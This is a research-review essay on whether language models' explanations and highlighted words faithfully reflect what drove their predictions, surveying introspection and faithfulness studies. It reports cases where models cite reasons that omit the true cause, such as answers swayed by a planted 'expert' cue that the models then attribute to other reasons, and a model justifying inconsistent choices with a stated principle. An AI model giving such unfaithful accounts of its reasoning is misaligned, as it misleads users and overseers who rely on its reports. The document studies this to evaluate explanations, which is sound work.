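### What human agreement is good for

Agreement with human annotators can't show how a model reached its prediction, because the human marks stay the same whatever the model does. Brandl and Eberle compared four models with one set of human marks per text. If an engineer retrained one of those models to rely on different words, but it still listed the same words as before, its agreement score would not change.

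Many users want to know whether the label is right and don't need to know how the model chose it. A list of relevant words can help them even if those words played no part in the decision. For example, a labour inspector who sees an article flagged for excessive overtime can read the highlighted passage and judge whether it describes that. If it doesn't, the inspector has a reason to doubt the label.

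Elbakian and Carton distinguish two kinds of mistake that matter for such checks. A model may find the right evidence but misinterpret it, which a person can correct by reading the same passage. Or it may miss key evidence, and then someone who reads only the highlights will probably miss it too. This makes recall more important than precision when a mistake would be serious. Kappa combines missed evidence and unnecessary highlights into one score, so a study meant for this use should report recall separately.

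Agreement is also the right measure for someone who wants a model to speed up annotation, because the purpose is to match human marks. If Llama-3.1's kappa on the forced labour articles about abuse of vulnerability was 0.16, the top of the range, then, given its average list length, it would have found about two thirds of the words that annotators marked. Only about one in seven of the words it suggested would have been words that annotators had also marked. An annotator could use such a list to find places worth reading, but would have to delete most of it and still search the rest of the article.

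Brandl and Eberle's scores cover only texts that the model had classified correctly, so they don't show what a list looks like when the label is wrong. A model that has wrongly labelled a mixed review as positive might list the review's few words of praise, and a hurried reader might accept the label because of them. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* warns that people rely too much on explanations that sound logical but start from false facts or assumptions. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* argues that prompted explanations are useful for promoting critical thinking rather than for understanding the model, and calls for guardrails when users request them. One simple safeguard for a classifier would be to request the best evidence against the label too, so the reader of the mixed review also sees the complaints.

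## Whether the named words reveal the model's own decision process

Llama-3-8B may have named "children" and "playing" for the soccer pair because those words made its label more likely, or because it incorrectly inferred from the two sentences which words should matter.

On the first account, a model has some access to what drove its answer. The same weights produce the label and the list of words, and if both are in one chat, the model's internal states from reading the text are still available when it writes the list. On the second account, the model reasons about the text as an outsider would. Randl and colleagues' imitation argument is a version of this account.

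### A test that separates the accounts

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special relation people have to their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. Swapping word lists between models can test whether a model has privileged access to its decisions. If it does, it should name the words that decided its prediction better than another model of equal or greater ability can.

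Write S(A→B) for the score, such as the flip rate, that model A's word lists get on model B's decisions. The simplest comparison is S(A→A) − S(B→A). It can mislead if one model is generally better at picking words, so it helps to run the test in both directions:

D = [S(A→A) + S(B→B)] − [S(A→B) + S(B→A)]

Suppose A's lists change 30% of A's labels and 20% of B's, while B's lists change 35% of A's labels and 40% of B's. B's lists change more labels on both models, so B is better at picking influential words. But D is (30 + 40) − (20 + 35) = 15 points, so each model does relatively better on its own decisions.

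A positive D does not prove that a model has access to its own decision process. Suppose model A treats "slow" as a harsh criticism and model B doesn't. A will weigh "slow" heavily when it labels a review, and it will also pick "slow" when it is given the review again and asked which words matter. A's list will therefore fit its own decisions better than B's list does, even though A used no information about how it made them. The test rules out a generic outsider, but not one that weighs words the way A does. Ruling that out requires a case where the model's decision depends on something it would not pick as relevant on a fresh reading.

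### Stated factors and measured ones

Pawar and colleagues found that the order in which a model named three factors agreed only moderately with the factors' measured effects.

The first concerns the choice of a financial advisor for a client. Pawar and colleagues counted how often models cited each of the 18 client fields and compared this with the field's average effect. Citation frequency had a correlation of 0.90 with necessity, but within single decisions the correlation between the stated order and necessity averaged only 0.35. The models were good at naming the fields that matter in general, such as financial goals and age, and much worse at ranking what mattered for a particular client. An outsider who knows the subject would be expected to show the same pattern. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each single-decision score came from only three trials and compared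 only the three cited fields.

Second, different models named much the same factors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between two models' top three averaged 0.68 for the advisors. Two models choosing at random would share half a field on average. When two models cited the same fields, they usually agreed on their order too, with a score of 0.87. For risky prompts the overlap was 0.73, but this is less informative because each prompt contained only three or four risks to choose from. Lists this similar can contain little that is specific to the model that wrote them. But they don't refute the access account, because the models' decisions may also depend on similar fields, in which case accurate reports would look alike. Pawar and colleagues did not test one model's list on another model's decisions, although their data would allow it.

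They also tried prompts that gave the models a procedure, such as simulating their own answers to altered inputs. No procedure consistently improved the match between the words the models named and the words necessary to the prediction. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result in 2025 when they told models to imagine their own answers while rewriting inputs.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, inferred a model's reasons from many of its choices. Each question offered two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model picked an option and then named the single most important attribute. Questions about public policy and software had the same structure.

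For each model and theme, Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to the choices on 400 problems:

logit(p) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, and logit(p) is ln(p / (1 − p)). For each attribute f, d_f is A's level minus B's level, and β_f is the weight implied by the model's choices. The inferred driver of a decision is the attribute whose product β_f d_f most favours the predicted option. For example, suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1.0. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 towards A and safety contributes 2.0 towards B. The formula therefore predicts B, and safety is the driver even though efficacy has the larger weight.

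On 100 new problems per theme, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices. The attribute that the model named matched the driver 61.0% of the time. This match rate is modest, because often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. If the levels were evenly distributed, a model that named one of those attributes at random would match the driver roughly half the time. However, some mismatches occur because the formula predicts the wrong option. The driver will then favour that option, while the model will usually name an attribute that favours its actual choice.

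Freedman and Toni also had the same model score how decisive each attribute was in a new session, without asking it to choose. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. If a model could look back at what had just driven its choice, naming the attribute right after choosing should work better than this scoring, but on average it did not. This result is suggestive rather than decisive, because the two requests also differ in format and the average combines very different results. For drugs, scoring did better with GPT-5-mini without extended reasoning (79% against 67%), while for policy, naming did better with Qwen3-14B (70% against 46%).

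In two control versions, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named this attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, and according to the formula, it drove at most 1.6% of decisions. The models' reports correctly omitted it, but any sensible reader would have done the same.

### Swapping explanations between models

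*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* contains the closest thing to the cross-model test. The study covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model reads a record, such as a description of a patient, gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it. Five other models then predict its answer for a similar record, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar records are real ones from the same dataset and differ in at most two features, so nobody has to delete words or invent inputs. The measure is

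gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they gain 9 of the 30 percentage points available, or 30%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports gains of 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of records, which correspond to increases in accuracy of 4 to 11 percentage points.

An explanation can help a predictor without revealing anything about the model, since any sensible comment on a patient may be useful. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. They used only the three best models in each family, and predictors from neither model's family.

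| Family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were more useful than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The differences are too consistent to be chance, which is evidence against the view that a model explains itself only as an outsider would. But the differences are small. Another model's explanation gave 88 to 95% of the benefit, so most of what makes these explanations useful is available to an outsider.

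The rest of the advantage may not come from access either. Most of the models reason at length before answering, and a model can repeat points from its own reasoning that the outside explainer never saw. The Gemma models don't do this and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five. In a forum post about the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may also have learned facts about their own behaviour during training. A model could have learned that it tends to give weight to cholesterol without having access to the role cholesterol played for this patient. The same effect would arise if the same preferences shaped both a model's labels and its explanations.

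Some explanations misled the predictors. In 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Explanations don't cause every misprediction, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of only 78%, compared with the actual gain of 36%.

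These were free-text explanations, mostly of records with named fields, and only part of the result applies to word lists. A sentence can state that the patient's youth made heart disease unlikely, which helps a predictor know what to expect for an older patient. The word "age" alone doesn't show whether the patient's age made the disease more or less likely. This matters less in a film review, where a word like "awful" is clearly negative. The swapping procedure applies fully to word lists, since an experimenter can swap two models' lists when both gave a review the same label. The advantage may be smaller, though, because lists from different models overlap a good deal.

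Tests of other kinds of self-knowledge have also given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues, however, found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that Song and colleagues also found that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict another model's.

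### A cause the explanations leave out

A clearer test uses a cause that is not a good reason for the answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) preceded multiple-choice questions with a sentence stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the share of answers that picked that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

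This seems to count against the access account. The models could see the sentence, and it clearly caused many of their answers, yet they gave other reasons. But the request was "Why did you choose (X)? Because", which invites an argument for the option. Asking for the most influential words might have brought up "expert" more often, but the study didn't include such a request. The models were also small. Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that leading models no longer follow such cues the way older ones did, so the same experiment would reveal little about leading models.

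A model can also use a cause while producing an explanation that omits it. Eftekharizadeh therefore searched the models' internal activity for signs that the expert sentence influenced the explanation. In the most promising case, changing the activity along a direction that represented the cued option had a large effect on the explanation, but a direction computed in the same way from scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect. One test in the fourth model passed its control, although the interventions it compared differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that access is "not established", which is fair because the relevant activity could have been somewhere the search didn't cover.

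### Training models to report what matters

If untrained models rarely report such causes, they might learn to. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B's answer changed when they removed it. They chose the questions so that it changed about half the time. They then trained two models of the same size, a copy of Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether Qwen's answer would change and what the new answer would be. The scores, in per cent, were:

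| Model making the prediction | Both parts right | Whether the answer changes (F1) | What the answer becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so most of its predictions implied that the hint didn't matter. This fits what Eftekharizadeh found for the same model. With training, Qwen explained itself far better than Llama explained Qwen.

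Part of that 25-point lead arises because a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by just answering the question, while Llama has to learn where Qwen goes wrong. The 16-point lead on whether the answer changes is harder to explain this way, but the explanation could still be similar. A model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to follow a hint, and a copy of Qwen will be unsure about the same questions. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes a similar point about the experiment by Binder and colleagues, whose result could come from a model simulating its own response. Simulation draws on something that outsiders lack, but it differs from remembering what caused the earlier answer. That difference may not matter to someone who wants to know whether the hint affected the answer.

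The explaining model may not need to be the same model it explains, and similar internals seem to help more than size. In another task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's internal features respond to. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100, and two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions, scored 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64 or 74, depending on how the researchers connected it to the smaller model.

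A follow-up, *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), makes it less likely that such models only memorise how they used to behave. Training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour a little, so the explanations in the training data gradually go out of date. Guo and colleagues kept those explanations fixed and added a penalty that held the model's behaviour close to the original. Where the new behaviour still differed from the old, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for judgements of people's conduct in online stories, and 63% for refusals of requests, even though the training data described the old behaviour. Without the penalty, the effect disappeared.

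Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from one run into another and measured how much the answer and the explanation changed. The two changes had a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that answering and explaining share much of their computation. But the correlation was still 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations did not follow its current behaviour. Some of the correlation therefore has little to do with accurate reporting, which is the kind of problem Eftekharizadeh's controls are meant to catch.

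Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, gave a model preferences that no outsider could guess. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine, with random weights on features like noise and price. The training data contained only choices. In separate sessions, they asked the model to state the weights. Early in training, its choices already followed the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with those its choices implied. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

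So a model can come to describe its own preferences accurately without any training in describing them. In the early stage, the same weights produced both the choices and the descriptions, but the descriptions were still poor, so sharing weights is not enough to give a model access to its own preferences. Atkinson and colleagues traced the difference to where in the network the preferences were located. In models that described themselves badly, the choices depended most on layer 49 and the descriptions on layer 38. In models that described themselves well, both depended most on layer 38. However, these are standing preferences, and knowing that price usually matters to Gregor Samsa is different from knowing which word in a review decided its label.

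Training can also produce accurate reports that aren't based on the state they describe. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to state the activation of one of their own neurons. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the activation with another value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to predict the activation from other signals that usually accompany it. Including replaced values in the training fixed most of this. A model trained to name the words that decided its prediction could similarly learn which words usually matter, so a test would have to include cases where those words don't.

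### Reporting a position in the input

A word list also requires the model to point to a place in the text. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested whether models can do this when the text offers no clue. They gave three models a prompt with ten marked tokens. In some runs they left the text unchanged but altered the model's internal state at one of those tokens by adding a pattern that represents a concept. The models had to state which position was affected, or answer "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the models named the right one in 44 to 66% of altered runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

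Zou and colleagues found two small groups of attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that contribute to these answers. One group influences whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position it reports. When they redirected the second group's attention to a different token, the models most often reported that token.

Models therefore have some mechanism for reporting the position of an internal event, which the access account needs. But the event was artificial, and the researchers had tuned its strength and kept the concepts that models located best. Singh and colleagues suspect that models in such experiments detect only that something is unusual, since the models they tested often mistook a misleading prompt for an internal alteration. A word like "awful" isn't unusual in a hostile review, even when it decides the label, and the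 experiment doesn't show that the same heads would pick it out.

### Whether the tests suit the explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue in their 2026 position paper that real introspection is unlikely, because a model produces its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no information about that process. But the internal states left over from the prediction can provide that information if the model uses them, and experiments on models trained to explain their predictions suggest that some do. The claim has more support for models that are simply asked for an explanation without such training.

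Jacovi and Goldberg identified two assumptions behind the usual tests: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, and that similar inputs get similar decisions only if the reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models undermine both, because the models' answers vary between runs and are sensitive to trivial edits. They also reject the assumption that words contribute independently, since a model may answer from general knowledge and ignore the text. Tests that use a model's rewrites carry a further risk, because models can favour text that they wrote themselves.

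*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* appeared some months earlier, but its method avoids several of these problems. It uses real records instead of damaged or machine-written ones, allows two features to change together, and estimates how much of the failure comes from inconsistent answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues list the study among those that investigate faithfulness, but a footnote excludes its kind of measure because it is rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. That seems a mistake, because whether an explanation helps someone predict the model can be measured, and it is close to what many users want from an explanation. A different wording of the question could still change both the answers and the explanations under this method.

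Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether people can act on them. A model could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, or several models could argue different sides of a question. Yet they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which fits badly with this proposal. A doctor, like the labour inspector with a flagged article, can check the cited evidence without knowing whether it influenced the model's prediction. But an engineer needs to know this before removing a word from the training data because the model named it as the cause of an error. A list that any other model could have written is only a guess, which the engineer can test by masking the named words before changing anything.
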